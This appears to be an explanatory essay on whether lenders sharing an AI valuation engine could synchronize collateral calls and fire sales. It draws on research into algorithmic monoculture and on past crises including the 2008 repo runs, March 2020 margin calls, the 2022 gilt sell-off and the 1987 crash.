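More accurate information can make the group worse off. Each trader estimates the system's resilience with some error and sells if the estimate is below a cutoff. Suppose the cutoff is 0.5, a crisis occurs when resilience is below 0.5, and errors are spread evenly between -0.1 and 0.1. At a resilience of 0.55, a quarter of the traders sell even though no crisis follows. At 0.45, three quarters sell. If AI cuts the largest error to 0.01, nobody sells at 0.55 and everybody sells at 0.45. The crisis threshold is still 0.5, but small disturbances now cause less selling, and a slightly larger one causes everyone to sell.

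The other mechanism is common information. If traders rely mostly on a signal they all see, the same facts in the model can lead either to everyone staying or to everyone running. A shared valuation engine could serve as such a signal. A lender that gets a mark of 95 from a popular engine learns something about the bond and also that other lenders probably see the same mark. It may then sell collateral it would have kept if the mark had come from its own appraiser.

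Danielsson and Uthemann conclude that AI will probably make ordinary days calmer and extreme events worse. The calculation above fits that pattern, but their model has a single decision and no daily prices, so they don't derive the prediction about volatility. They also assume that AI systems act as rational maximisers. Lenders' software may instead follow fixed contract rules and make the calls automatically, without reasoning about what others will do.

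### The case for sharing

A supplier that serves many lenders can learn from more sales than any one of them sees, so its engine may well be more accurate. In the ten-lender example, a shared engine with a typical error of 5% would make a mistaken call 2.3% of the time. Ten separate engines with a typical error of 10%, and a correlation of 0.48 between their errors, would produce five or more mistaken calls 11% of the time. The shared engine causes fewer days with mass calls if its typical error is below about 8.2%. If the separate engines' errors were unrelated, that threshold would fall to about 4.5%. Whether sharing is a bad idea therefore depends largely on how similar the separate engines would be.

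Hedden and Raghavan, who also co-wrote the 2021 theorem, make this point in general terms in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026). They note that the models predicting harm from monoculture compare it with decision-makers whose errors are independent, but neither people nor algorithms are likely to make independent errors. They also propose a better kind of shared model, an *ensemble*, which pools the separate ones. In their hiring simulations with 1,000 applicants, firms sharing an ensemble chose best because every decision drew on everyone's information. Firms with separate models came close behind, and firms sharing one ordinary model did worst.

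An ensemble that averaged the ten lenders' engines would have the 7.3% error calculated above. If all ten used it, mistaken calls would fall by almost half overall, and five or more lenders would make them at once about 9% of the time, down from 11%. But all ten would make mistaken calls together about 9% of the time, compared with 0.4% if they had kept their separate engines. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse ten simultaneous calls are than five. Hedden and Raghavan themselves doubt that firms could easily build such ensembles.

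Their defence of monoculture also relies on hiring being exclusive. With a fixed number of jobs, about the same number of people go without one whichever algorithms firms use. They suggest that lending works similarly, because a borrower can take on only so much debt. That is reasonable for deciding who gets a loan, but collateral calls have no such limit. They contrast hiring with film awards, where every jury can choose the same actor, and marks on a bond are much more like film awards.

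A shared engine has other advantages for lenders and borrowers. Two independent valuations with 10% errors typically differ by about 14%, so a borrower and lender using separate engines will often disagree about a margin call. If they use the same engine on the same data, they get the same value. Separate engines also let borrowers shop around. Among ten lenders with unrelated 10% errors, the highest valuation is on average 15% too high, and a borrower looking for the biggest loan will go to that lender. A common engine removes the incentive to shop around, and when an asset loses value, all the lenders find out at once. That can prevent losses from building up behind stale marks, and a lender who demands a small amount early may avoid demanding a large amount later.

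Each of these benefits has a drawback. When two marks differ, at least one is wrong, and sharing an engine removes that warning along with the dispute. Hedden and Raghavan argue that problems are easier to find when a single algorithm determines the outcome, since there is only one thing to inspect, but this requires that somebody can inspect it and does so before the margin calls go out. Competition offers some protection, because a lender with a better engine could profit by refinancing borrowers whom others had undervalued, but refinancing takes longer than the day or so that a borrower has to answer a call.

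Hedden and Raghavan think the strongest objection to monoculture may be that it stops people from learning. They proved, in a simple model of repeated choices between two options, that given enough time, separate groups are more likely to discover the better option than one group with pooled information. A group that has bad luck early on with the better option may never try it again. Something similar could happen if a common engine undervalued a type of building. Lenders would avoid those buildings and few buyers could finance a purchase, so there would be little new evidence that the engine was wrong.

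### Why the data rarely settle it

One might hope to measure the problem by collecting many lenders' marks and checking how closely they move together. But marks move together when value moves as well as when errors do. In the notation from the first section, lender *i*'s mark is *mᵢ* = *v* + *eᵢ*. If errors are unrelated to value, the covariance between two lenders' marks, which measures how much they move together, is

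variance of *v* + *r* *s*²

and a supervisor who has only the marks sees only the sum. Suppose that every engine's marks change by a typical 10% a month, and the changes have a correlation of 0.48. Perhaps the asset's true value moves by a typical 6.9% a month, and each engine adds an unrelated error of 7.2%. Or perhaps the true value never moves, and the engines have 10% errors with a correlation of 0.48. Both explanations produce exactly the same variances and correlations. Under the first, the engines are sharing nothing but the truth, and under the second every joint movement is a shared mistake.

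*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) found a similar difficulty in research on language models. Earlier studies had concluded that models agree with each other more than their accuracy would predict. When Jo and colleagues reanalysed 72 models' answers to 14,042 exam questions and accounted for differences in difficulty, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it turned slightly negative. A hard question acts like a common shock in valuation, because it makes every model more likely to err at once. They also proved that for any pattern of right and wrong answers, a sufficiently detailed account of the questions and models can make the models look independent.

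Excess correlation is hardest to measure when the models are similar, which is when measuring it would be most useful. When Jo and colleagues looked only at OpenAI's models, which probably share much of their design, their method found almost no excess correlation. Without different models for comparison, it attributed every shared mistake to a hard question. The correlation reappeared when they added other companies' models. Likewise, if every lender in a market uses one engine, their marks agree perfectly but can't show whether the engine is right.

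Telling the two apart takes evidence from outside the engines. Unhurried sales are the best source, but as earlier sections showed, they can be slow to arrive. An appraiser who uses a different method and has not seen the engine's figure can also provide a comparison. If a supplier updates its engine and only its customers cut their marks that day, the update is a much more likely cause than a change in the asset, although the new marks could still be more accurate. This test requires some lenders who use a different engine, and a record of who uses which.

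## How haircuts and margins behaved in past crises

Lenders have sent out waves of collateral calls several times in the past twenty years, and none of the waves described below depended on a shared AI valuation engine. These episodes are the best available evidence on the last three links of the chain, in which markdowns lead to collateral calls, calls lead to sales, and sales lower prices again.

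A lender can lower the mark, raise the haircut, or refuse to renew the loan, which amounts to a haircut of 100%. A valuation engine directly affects only the mark, so it matters how much of each crisis came from lower marks and how much from higher haircuts and refusals to renew.

### The run on repo

In a repo, short for repurchase agreement, a borrower sells a bond and promises to buy it back at a slightly higher price, often the next day. A borrower that sells a $100 bond for $80 has in effect borrowed $80 at a 20% haircut. Before 2008, American securities dealers such as Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns paid for a large part of their bond holdings this way. Most of the loans lasted a night or a few days, so lenders could quickly change their terms or stop lending.

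Gorton and Metrick (2012), in *Securitized banking and the run on repo*, obtained the haircuts that one high-quality dealer and its trading partners, also high-quality dealers, applied to nine classes of collateral from January 2007 to January 2009. In the first half of 2007 the average haircut was zero for every class. The averages for some of the classes then rose as follows (the 2008 column includes January 2009):

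| Collateral | First half of 2007 | Second half of 2007 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate bonds rated AA to AAA | 0% | 0% | 0.9% |
| Bonds backed by car, credit-card and student loans, rated A to AAA | 0% | 0.9% | 9.5% |
| Mortgage-backed bonds rated AA to AAA | 0% | 1.8% | 17.1% |
| Collateralized debt obligations (bonds backed by pools of other bonds) rated AA to AAA | 0% | 8.3% | 53.5% |
| Subprime bonds and other mortgage- and asset-backed bonds without a market price | 0% | 7.7% | 68.0% |
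| Average of all nine classes | 0% | 3.9% | 27.2% |

The average haircut across the nine classes of collateral peaked at nearly 50% in late 2008. Part of that peak reflects dealers' refusal to accept some classes at all, which Gorton and Metrick counted as a 100% haircut. This happened to three of the nine classes. If dealers had stopped accepting all three by the time of the peak, those classes contributed 33 points to the average, and the other six had a mean haircut of a little under 25%. The average also counts every class equally, however little of it dealers pledged, because nobody had data on the amounts.

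To find out what drove the increases, Gorton and Metrick compared weekly changes in haircuts with changes in a subprime mortgage index, a measure of banks' fear of lending to each other, the expected volatility of the collateral, and controls such as share prices and interest rates. They did this for the five classes where they could. Only expected volatility helped explain the changes in haircuts, and only for three of the five classes. This fits the value-at-risk rule in Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model, where the lender asks for more margin when it expects larger price swings. But this is limited evidence, because Gorton and Metrick measured "expected" volatility by how much prices moved over the following four weeks, which no lender could have known in advance. They also say that too many things changed at once to separate the causes.

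Prices were falling at the same time, even for bonds unrelated to housing. The extra yield that investors demanded on AAA bonds backed by commercial mortgages averaged 0.26 percentage points in the first half of 2007 and 4.19 points in 2008. If a bond loses about 5% of its value per point of extra yield, and other interest rates don't change, that increase lowers its price by about 18%. A dealer who could borrow 100 against such a bond in early 2007 could therefore borrow only about 82 in 2008 at a zero haircut, and 68 at the 17.1% haircut for highly rated mortgage-backed bonds. The lower price reduced borrowing by 18 and the higher haircut reduced it by another 14. This rough calculation from period averages suggests that the two effects were of similar size for good collateral. For the worst collateral, the higher haircut (or the lender's withdrawal) reduced borrowing more than the lower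 price did.

### Lenders who left instead

Krishnamurthy, Nagel and Orlov (2014), in *Sizing Up Repo*, studied tri-party repo, a different part of the market, and found a different pattern. In tri-party repo, a clearing bank stands between the borrower and the lender, holds the collateral and values it. The lenders are mainly money market funds, which promise investors their money back on demand, and securities lenders, which invest the cash they receive for lending out shares and bonds. Krishnamurthy and colleagues combined the loan terms in the money market funds' regulatory filings with survey data on the securities lenders.

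Haircuts on corporate bonds and private asset-backed securities (those without government support) rose only from about 3–4% in 2007 to about 5–7% by 2010. Lending against private asset-backed securities changed far more, falling from $196 billion in mid-2007 to about $14 billion in early 2009, and money market funds' share of that lending fell from $31 billion to zero.

*Repo Runs* (Copeland, Martin and Walker, 2011) uses daily data from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York for July 2008 to January 2010, covering more than three-quarters of tri-party repo activity. The average margin across all collateral was 2.8% in the year to mid-2009 and 2.7% in the calmer months that followed. Margin here is the excess collateral as a share of the loan, which is almost the same as the haircut when both are small. On a typical day, dealers pledged the same amount of each type of collateral as the day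 before.

Lehman was the exception. On Monday 8 September 2008, 69 investors were lending to it in the tri-party market. By Friday there were 41, and the following Monday, when Lehman's parent company filed for bankruptcy, there were 16. Yet until 9 September its margins were within about 0.1 percentage points of those of other large dealers, and on Friday they were only 1.1 points higher, mostly because its remaining collateral was of lower quality. Lehman itself may have caused some of the decline in lending, as its clients moved their accounts and it sold bonds to raise cash. But a dealer watching its own margins would have had almost no warning of trouble.

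The tri-party market looks calmer than it might have been, partly because the daily data start in July 2008, four months after the collapse of Bear Stearns. By then the Federal Reserve had also opened an emergency overnight lending facility for dealers, which Copeland and colleagues think may have reassured lenders even when no dealer was using it.

### What reconciles the two pictures

Both sets of findings can be right because the lenders were different. In bilateral repo, where borrower and lender deal directly, the lenders in these data were dealers. A dealer knows how to hold and sell a difficult bond, so a bigger haircut is adequate protection. A money market fund that ends up with a 30-year bond may not be allowed to keep it. Its own investors may also withdraw as soon as they read that it has lent to a troubled firm, however good the collateral. For such a fund, it is safer to stop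 lending than to ask for a bigger haircut. Tri-party margins are also slow to change, because they are set in an appendix to a legal agreement and a change could take a day or two.

Copeland and colleagues call their explanation plausible but unproven. They tested the contrast with a second set of bilateral data, on loans from dealers to clients such as hedge funds, and found that margins there also rose sharply. By early 2009, the gap between bilateral and tri-party margins on subprime collateral was more than 40 percentage points. The greater riskiness of hedge funds cannot fully explain the contrast, because Gorton and Metrick saw the same rise in loans between dealers, and dealers were also the borrowers in the tri-party market. ICMA, the trade body for international bond and repo markets, similarly interprets the evidence as showing that lenders at first responded by cutting credit lines,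 shortening loans and accepting fewer kinds of collateral.

The total effect of the run is still uncertain. Gorton and Metrick's figure of a $2 trillion shortfall for banks, from a 20% haircut in a $10 trillion market, is an example and not an estimate. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that tri-party repo had financed only about 4% of the $5.2 trillion of private asset-backed securities. This funding shrank by $182 billion, which was 13% of the $1.4 trillion fall in short-term funding for these assets. Asset-backed commercial paper, a type of short-term debt, shrank by $662 billion. Krishnamurthy and colleagues had no data on amounts in the bilateral market, where haircuts rose most.

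The total loss of repo funding was small, but it was concentrated among the dealers who relied most on private collateral, including Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Merrill Lynch and Citigroup. These dealers later borrowed the most from the Federal Reserve's emergency programmes. Even a modest rise in haircuts can be serious for a firm with very high leverage. A dealer that borrows as much as it can at a 4% haircut can hold $25 of bonds for each $1 of its own money. At 6% it can hold $16.70, so it has to sell a third of its bonds. Dealers usually borrow less than this maximum.

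### Leverage that follows value at risk

A firm may also cut its borrowing when no lender has asked it to. In *Liquidity and Leverage* (2010), Tobias Adrian and Hyun Song Shin showed that large American investment banks raised their leverage when their assets grew and lowered it when their assets shrank. By contrast, if a household doesn't borrow more, its leverage falls when its house gains value, because the mortgage becomes a smaller share of that value.

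Adrian and Shin attributed the banks' behaviour to value at risk. Suppose that a bank keeps its equity equal to its VaR, and that each dollar of assets has a VaR of *v*. Then

equity = *v* × assets, so leverage = assets / equity = 1/*v*

If a bank holds just enough equity to cover its value-at-risk (VaR), and its VaR is 4% of its assets, it can hold assets worth 25 times its equity. If markets become more volatile and VaR doubles to 8%, it can hold only 12.5 times its equity, so it must sell half its assets even if it has lost nothing. *Procyclical Leverage and Value-at-Risk* (2014) confirmed that banks' leverage tended to fall as VaR per dollar of assets rose.

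A borrower facing a haircut *h* can hold assets worth at most 1/*h* times its own money, and the limit it sets for itself follows the same formula. If lender and borrower both estimate risk from recent price swings, the lender raises the haircut at about the same time as the borrower lowers its limit. Balance sheets then show that the borrower sold, but not which rule made it sell. Firms can synchronize in this way without common software if they look at the same prices and apply the same sort of rule.

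### March 2020 at the clearing houses

After 2008, regulators moved much of the trade in derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else) to clearing houses. A clearing house stands between buyer and seller and guarantees the contract to both. It collects *variation margin*, which covers price changes that have already happened, and *initial margin*, a reserve against losses if a member defaults. Variation margin resembles a margin call after a markdown, and initial margin serves the same purpose as a haircut.

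Margin calls rose sharply in the Covid-19 panic of March 2020, according to *Review of margining practices* (2022), a joint study by the Basel Committee, CPMI and IOSCO, the international bodies for bank supervisors, payment systems and securities regulators. The study surveyed nearly all clearing houses and a smaller sample of their members, clients and supervisors. Daily variation margin calls rose from about $25 billion in February to a peak of $140 billion on 9 March, and exceeded $100 billion on five more days that month. Required initial margin rose by about $300 billion, or 40%, from the end of February to mid-March.

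Initial margin rose by 62% for exchange-traded derivatives, which accounted for about two-thirds of the total increase, but by only about 20% for interest-rate swaps and currency contracts. Some small clearing houses raised their requirements by more than 150% within five days.

To see whether trading or the margin models had caused the increase in margin, the clearing houses recalculated the margin on the positions open at the start of March as if nobody had traded afterwards. Requirements on these unchanged portfolios rose about as much as actual ones, so most of the increase came from market volatility and the models' sensitivity to it. Most of the models required more margin at the same time, even though they used different lengths of price history, confidence levels and assumed times for closing a position.

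A clearing house passes variation margin on to the firms on the winning side but keeps initial margin. Some clearing houses held intraday variation margin payments until the end of the day, so winners had to wait for money that losers had already paid. Members and clients usually keep more collateral at clearing houses than the rules require, and they increased that excess by about $115 billion, bringing the total increase in collateral to about $415 billion. Slightly less than half of it was cash. The firms drew on deposits and central bank reserves, and some clients borrowed through repo or sold assets. Only 46% of the members surveyed had the data and tools to estimate a clearing house's margin call before it arrived.

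Clients mostly avoided fire sales, and the Basel Committee, CPMI and IOSCO attribute this partly to central banks' support for funding markets. More than half of the clients surveyed reported no significant increase in their need for cash, but some needed far more than they had planned for.

In March 2020, initial margin rose little on derivatives that did not go through a clearing house, even though most banks calculate it with the same formula, the Standard Initial Margin Model (SIMM), developed by an industry association. Average collateral under the regulatory margin rules was $47.5 billion in February, $50.7 billion in March and $43.2 billion in April. Margin rose sharply at clearing houses, which use different models.

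SIMM was stable because its designers made it slow to respond to volatility. As a result, the share of cases in which a one-day price move exceeded the margin held rose from under 1% in February to over 5% in March, and the average excess rose from less than $5 million to more than $100 million. SIMM sets a reserve, not a value, so the comparison is weak evidence about shared marks. But it shows that how sensitive models are can matter more for the timing of margin calls than whether firms share them.

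### The gilt sales of September 2022

British pension schemes promise payments decades ahead, and the present value of those promises rises when long-term interest rates fall. Many schemes protect themselves through *liability-driven investment* (LDI), holding long-dated British government bonds, called gilts, and interest-rate derivatives that gain value when rates fall. They often do this with borrowed money so that the rest of their funds can stay in shares and other assets. When rates rise, the gilts lose value and lenders ask for more collateral. The present value of the scheme's promises falls too, so the scheme may be better off overall, but that gain produces no cash to use as collateral.

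On 23 September 2022 the British government announced large tax cuts without saying how it would pay for them. The yield on 30-year gilts was about 3.8% the day before and rose above 5% within days. A 30-year bond that pays 3.8% a year is worth 100 at a yield of 3.8% and about 81.6 at a yield of 5%. A fund that held 100 of these bonds, financed with 70 of debt and 30 of its own money, would have only 11.6 of its own money left. To return to its original leverage, it would have to raise 12.9 from its investors or sell 42.9 of gilts, more than half of its remaining holdings, even if no lender raised its haircut.

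Many smaller pension schemes invested through pooled funds, whose managers had to ask each scheme for money. Schemes whose trustees met rarely could take days or weeks to send it. Managers who could not wait had to sell gilts, and because the funds held such similar bonds, there were few other natural buyers.

Jon Cunliffe, then a deputy governor of the Bank of England, wrote to a parliamentary committee in October 2022 that without intervention, LDI funds might have had to sell at least £50 billion of long-dated gilts in a short time, when average trading had been about £12 billion a day. On 28 September the Bank said it would buy long-dated gilts, and the 30-year yield fell by about a percentage point that day. The Bank bought £19.3 billion of gilts before stopping on 14 October, and had sold them all by the following January.

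The government had not changed its budget on 28 September, so a fall in yields of that size suggests that forced selling, or the fear of it, caused much of the earlier rise. It did not cause all of it, since yields climbed back towards 5% in the second week of October, as the end of the purchases approached, and came down for longer only after the government dropped most of the tax cuts. The episode was therefore a common shock that forced sales then enlarged. Gilts trade all day, and nobody seriously disputed their market prices when the margin calls went out.

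### April 2025

Large margin calls do not always lead to a rescue. On 2 April 2025 the US government announced tariffs on imports from most countries, and the S&P 500 index of large US companies fell by more than 10% over the next two trading days. The *Financial Times* reported that several big banks had sent hedge funds their largest margin calls since early 2020 because the funds' holdings had lost value. The newspaper relied on people familiar with the calls, so their size is less certain than in the 2020 data.

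Some funds also closed leveraged bets on the gap between Treasury bonds and interest-rate swaps, which probably added to a rise in long-term yields. Share prices recovered much of their loss after the government suspended most of the tariffs on 9 April, and the Federal Reserve did not need to start emergency purchases. It is impossible to know whether the selling would have caused further selling if the tariffs had stayed.

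### Prices, haircuts and missing lenders

| Episode | Falling prices | Higher haircuts or initial margin | Lenders leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral repo, 2007–08 | Large | Large, and about as important as prices for good collateral | Complete for three of nine classes |
| Tri-party repo, 2007–09 | Large, since much of the collateral was similar | Small, around two percentage points | The main channel for private asset-backed securities and for Lehman |
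| Clearing houses, March 2020 | Large, up to $140 billion of calls in a day | Large, about $300 billion | None, since clearing houses kept guaranteeing trades |
| Gilts, September 2022 | The main channel | Minor | Minor before the Bank of England stepped in |
| Hedge funds, April 2025 | Apparently the main channel | Little public evidence | Little public evidence |

Margin calls can thus synchronize without any shared AI model, because borrowers may own the same asset, lenders may apply similar risk rules, or lenders may all fear the same borrower. The harm from shared AI models is whatever they add to this baseline, and past crises do not show how large that addition would be.

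The gilt episode shows that a lower mark alone can force sales, but a valuation engine could also raise haircuts or cause lenders to withdraw. If a lender sets haircuts from the volatility of its own marks, a sudden error that lowers the mark also makes the asset look riskier, so the borrower faces a higher haircut as well. Lenders might stop lending altogether if they learned that an engine many of them used was unreliable. In 2008 they were harshest on collateral that had no market price, and a discredited engine would suddenly leave more assets without a price lenders trusted. But 2008 also suggests that engines could help, because a lender with a credible estimate of an unpriced bond's value has less reason to refuse it.

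Past losses are an uncertain guide to how bad a synchronized fire sale could get, because central banks stepped in during 2008, 2020 and 2022 and nobody observed how far the selling would have gone without them. In 2022 the Bank of England could buy the gilts that the funds were selling because it already dealt in them. A central bank would find it much harder to do the same for thinly traded corporate bonds or the loans of small property companies, which are the assets lenders are most likely to value with a model.

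## Past cases of many firms following one formula, rating or price feed

A shared valuation engine would put one calculation behind many firms' decisions, as simpler tools have done before. In 1987 many pension funds followed the same type of trading formula, and in 2007 many hedge funds used similar models to pick shares. Before 2008 investors relied on the same few rating agencies, and in October 2025 a crypto exchange valued its customers' collateral using prices from trading on its own platform. The 1987 formula and the 2007 models were reasonable for any one firm, and the damage came from many firms acting on them together. Many of the mortgage ratings, and the exchange's prices, were wrong. A more accurate engine would help only with errors like these, not with the damage from many firms acting together.

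### Portfolio insurance in October 1987

Portfolio insurance was supposed to let a pension fund own shares while limiting its losses. A vendor's computer model, based on the theory of option prices, calculated how much of the fund to keep in shares at each level of the market. The fund sold as the market fell and bought as it rose. Most vendors made these trades in stock index futures, contracts that track the whole market and are cheaper to trade than hundreds of separate shares.

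The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which Nicholas Brady chaired, estimated that vendors were managing $60–90 billion with portfolio insurance, more than four times as much as at the start of 1987. A typical model called for selling more than 20% of a portfolio after a 10% fall in the market. The market fell about 10% between Wednesday 14 October and Friday 16 October, after poor trade figures and a bill to end tax breaks for takeovers. The insurers should therefore have sold at least $12 billion by Friday evening, but they had sold less than $4 billion. One client learned over the weekend that its model required it to sell 70% of its remaining shares on Monday.

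Other traders knew how the formulas worked and could see that the insurers had sold less than the formulas required, so some sold first, hoping to buy back at lower prices. On Monday the Dow Jones index fell 22.6%. Portfolio insurers sold about $4 billion in futures, over 40% of the volume not traded by the exchange's own floor traders, and three of them sold almost $2 billion of shares directly. Their sales since Wednesday still totaled less than $10 billion, while the Task Force estimated that the formulas called for $20–30 billion over the whole episode.

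The selling stopped on Tuesday. Before the market opened, the Federal Reserve promised to supply cash, but an early rally failed as the portfolio insurers sold more. At 12:15 p.m. the Chicago Mercantile Exchange suspended futures trading, which cut most insurers off from the market, and the Dow gained 125 points in 45 minutes. When futures trading resumed, the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. This looks like good evidence that the insurers' formulas were driving prices down, but the suspension also took an alarmingly low futures price off investors' screens and led investors who had been buying cheap futures to buy shares again. Large companies then announced share buybacks, and the Dow closed up 102 points.

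How much of the crash the formulas caused is disputed. The futures regulator, the CFTC (1988), argued that the supposed cascade between futures and shares was at most a brief technical adjustment, caused by a change in what investors thought shares were worth. The amounts give this view some support, since sales of $10 billion were about 0.3% of a stock market worth over $3 trillion, yet prices fell by almost a third. London had already dropped 10% on Monday before New York opened. The economist Richard Roll found in *The International Crash of October 1987* (1988) that 19 of 23 national markets fell by more than 20% that month, and few of those countries had much portfolio insurance. The Dow took until 1989 to regain its peak, whereas prices usually recover sooner after a pure fire sale. The formulas probably made the fall faster and deeper, but they are unlikely to explain most of it.

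No lender forced these sales, and share prices were known without a model. The vendors wrongly assumed that each client could sell at the current price, which was true only if the others were not selling. A lender that plans to sell collateral after a markdown makes the same assumption. Just as traders sold ahead of the insurers, outsiders who can predict when a popular valuation engine will mark down a bond could sell it before the collateral calls go out.

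### Quantitative funds in August 2007

The funds that lost heavily in the second week of August 2007 chose shares by computer. They bought some and sold others short, borrowing and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. Because the two sides were about equal, a rise or fall in the whole market should have had little effect on the funds. The S&P 500 rose on 7 and 8 August, while these funds had some of their worst days ever. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that one Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30% in a week.

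Khandani and Lo (2007) could not see the funds' trades, so in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* they simulated a simple strategy of the same general type. Each day it bought the previous day's worst performers and sold the best performers short. It lost 6.85% from Tuesday to Thursday and made 5.92% on Friday. Real funds borrowed to enlarge such returns, and they borrowed more over time because competition had cut the profit on each trade. By 2007 the simulated strategy needed total positions of about nine times its capital to earn what it had earned in 1998 with positions of twice its capital.

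With positions of eight times capital, the strategy lost 4.6% on Tuesday, 11.3% on Wednesday and 11.4% on Thursday, then gained 23.7% on Friday. A fund that began Tuesday with $100 would have had about $75 on Thursday evening and $93 on Friday evening. If it had halved its positions on Thursday night, to satisfy a lender or its own risk limits, it would have ended Friday with $84, and more than half of its $16 loss would have come from selling before the rebound.

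Khandani and Lo think that at least one large portfolio was liquidated quickly in August 2007, perhaps because of margin calls on mortgage investments. The liquidation moved prices against every fund with similar positions, and some of those funds cut their positions too. The positions were similar mainly because the funds had studied the same historical data and found the same patterns. Many managers also used risk models from the same few vendors, including MSCI/Barra, Northfield and APT. Khandani and Lo thought these products almost certainly gave their users common exposures, but they had no data on which funds used which product. The episode is therefore stronger evidence for the danger of similar holdings than for the danger of shared software.

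The simulated strategy had no unusual losses during the near-collapse of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management in 1998. Khandani and Lo suggest that by 2007 such strategies held more money and used more leverage, and that more firms ran them alongside credit investments. In a second paper with the same title, Khandani and Lo (2008) used records of individual trades to look for when the selling began. They found a burst of selling on the morning of 1 August and a longer one on 6 August, and concluded that firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had pulled back starting on 8 August. They stressed that all of this evidence was indirect.

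Much of the move in these shares' prices reversed on Friday without a rescue, either because the sellers had finished or because investors with cash had noticed the bargains. A fund that could wait would have found that its estimates of value had not suddenly become wrong. The recovery could come within a day because the shares traded constantly.

### Downgrades that insurers acted on together

Credit ratings can synchronize sales because regulations use them. American insurers must hold capital against each bond according to its rating. In the early 2000s a life insurer needed capital of about 1.3% of a bond's value if the bond was rated BBB, the lowest investment grade, and about 4.6% if it was rated BB, one grade lower. A downgrade from BBB to BB could more than triple the requirement for every life insurer that held the bond.

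*Regulatory Pressure and Fire Sales in the Corporate Bond Market* (2011), by Andrew Ellul, Chotibhak Jotikasthira and Christian Lundblad, examines insurers' sales of downgraded bonds from 2001 to 2005. Insurers then owned over a third of investment-grade corporate bonds, so when they sold, many of the natural buyers were missing. Insurers with the least capital to spare were the most likely to sell. Bonds that were especially exposed to this selling fell in price and later recovered, which would not have happened if the fall had reflected only bad news about the companies. The falls appeared larger when the insurance industry was in trouble and other buyers were short of capital.

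The ratings in this case were mostly reasonable, since the companies had become riskier. The extra loss came from the capital rule and the number of insurers subject to it. Ratings also move in steps, so a downgrade takes every insurer across the same line on the same day. A valuation model that updates its marks a little each day would not create such a step, but a contract that requires collateral once the mark falls below a fixed level would. Insurers could usually sell over weeks, which gave them an advantage over a fund facing a collateral call.

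### Mortgage ratings that were wrong

The ratings of mortgage securities before 2008 are a clearer example of shared error. Banks pooled mortgages and sold the income from each pool in layers, with losses falling on the bottom layer first. Three agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch, rated nearly all of these layers. To do so, they had to estimate how often borrowers would default and how likely they were to default together.

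Suppose that two loans each have a 10% chance of default, and a security loses money only if both default. If the defaults are unrelated, the chance of a loss is 1%. If they have a correlation of 0.3, it is 3.7%, and if one cause drives both, such as a national fall in house prices, it is 10%. The agencies had little data on such a fall, because house prices had not dropped nationwide since the 1930s. Investors who bought securities backed by different pools were less protected than they seemed, because all the ratings relied on the same assumption.

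The agencies also let banks see how the calculation worked. In *The Alchemy of CDO Credit Ratings* (2009), Efraim Benmelech and Jennifer Dlugosz examined 3,912 layers of collateralized debt obligations and found their structures strikingly uniform. They linked this to the banks' use of the agencies' own rating software, which let a bank adjust a deal until as much of it as possible received the top rating. A borrower who can run a lender's valuation engine could similarly pledge the assets that the engine overvalues most. Shared errors would then build up in lenders' collateral before anyone noticed them.

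The original ratings had been too high, and correcting them produced a wave of downgrades. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis, reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated AAA in 2006 were later downgraded. The downgrades hit investors whose rules required high ratings, in the same months as the haircut increases described in the last section. The securities had already lost value by then, and the downgrades were a delayed shock to many investors at once.

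Ratings could trigger collateral calls directly, as happened to the insurance group AIG. It had sold protection against losses on such securities, under contracts that required it to post collateral if their value fell or if its own rating did. According to the Commission, Goldman Sachs demanded $1.8 billion in July 2007, AIG disputed the marks, and it paid $450 million two weeks later. The dispute gave AIG time, but the low marks were closer to what the securities would sell for. When the agencies downgraded AIG on 15 September 2008, the contracts required it to post more than $10 billion of further collateral, and the Federal Reserve lent it up to $85 billion the next day. If all of AIG's counterparties had used the same valuation engine, the dispute might have been shorter and the crisis might have come sooner.

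### Whether accounting rules forced sales

When valuations fall, an owner without a collateral call may still have to act because of how its accounts record the loss. A firm using fair-value accounting reports an asset at its current market price, while one using historical-cost accounting reports roughly what it paid, unless it decides the loss is lasting. During the crisis, critics argued that fair-value rules turned temporary price falls into losses of capital and so forced owners to sell.

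Suppose an insurer paid 100 for a mortgage security now worth 60 in the market, and must hold capital equal to 23% of the security's reported value. If it reports the security at cost, selling for 60 reduces its capital by 40 and its requirement by 23, leaving it worse off by 17. It would need a price above 77 to improve its position. If it reports fair value, it has already taken the loss of 40, so selling for 60 causes no further loss and reduces its requirement by 13.8. It could then accept any price above 46.2 and still improve its capital position (ignoring tax). This effect requires both the capital rule and the accounting rule.

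In *Did Capital Requirements and Fair Value Accounting Spark Fire Sales in Distressed Mortgage-Backed Securities?* (2012), Craig Merrill, Taylor Nadauld, René Stulz and Shane Sherlund compared about 5,000 repeat sales of such securities by insurance companies from 2006 to 2009. Insurers sold similar securities at much lower prices if they had both become short of capital through losses in their ordinary insurance business and recognised fair-value losses. Because the capital shortage came from the insurance business, it is hard to attribute the low prices to these insurers owning worse mortgages.

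*A Convenient Scapegoat* (2012), by Brad Badertscher, Jeffrey Burks and Peter Easton, reached the opposite conclusion about commercial banks. It found that fair-value losses had little effect on the banks' regulatory capital and that sales of securities did not rise during the crisis, either across the industry or at individual banks. Christian Laux and Christian Leuz had made a similar argument in *Did Fair-Value Accounting Contribute to the Financial Crisis?* (2010), partly because fair values had little effect on most banks' capital ratios.

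Both sets of findings can be true because American capital rules at the time let banks ignore many unrealised losses on debt securities, while many insurers had no such protection. The insurers' evidence shows that the mechanism exists, and the banks' evidence suggests that it did not drive the crisis as a whole. But historical cost accounting can also spread selling pressure to other markets. In a later study of insurers, *Is Historical Cost Accounting a Panacea?* (2015), Ellul, Jotikasthira, Lundblad and Yihui Wang found that those able to keep securities at cost were less likely to sell downgraded ones. Instead they sold unrelated bonds that had risen in value, to book the profit.

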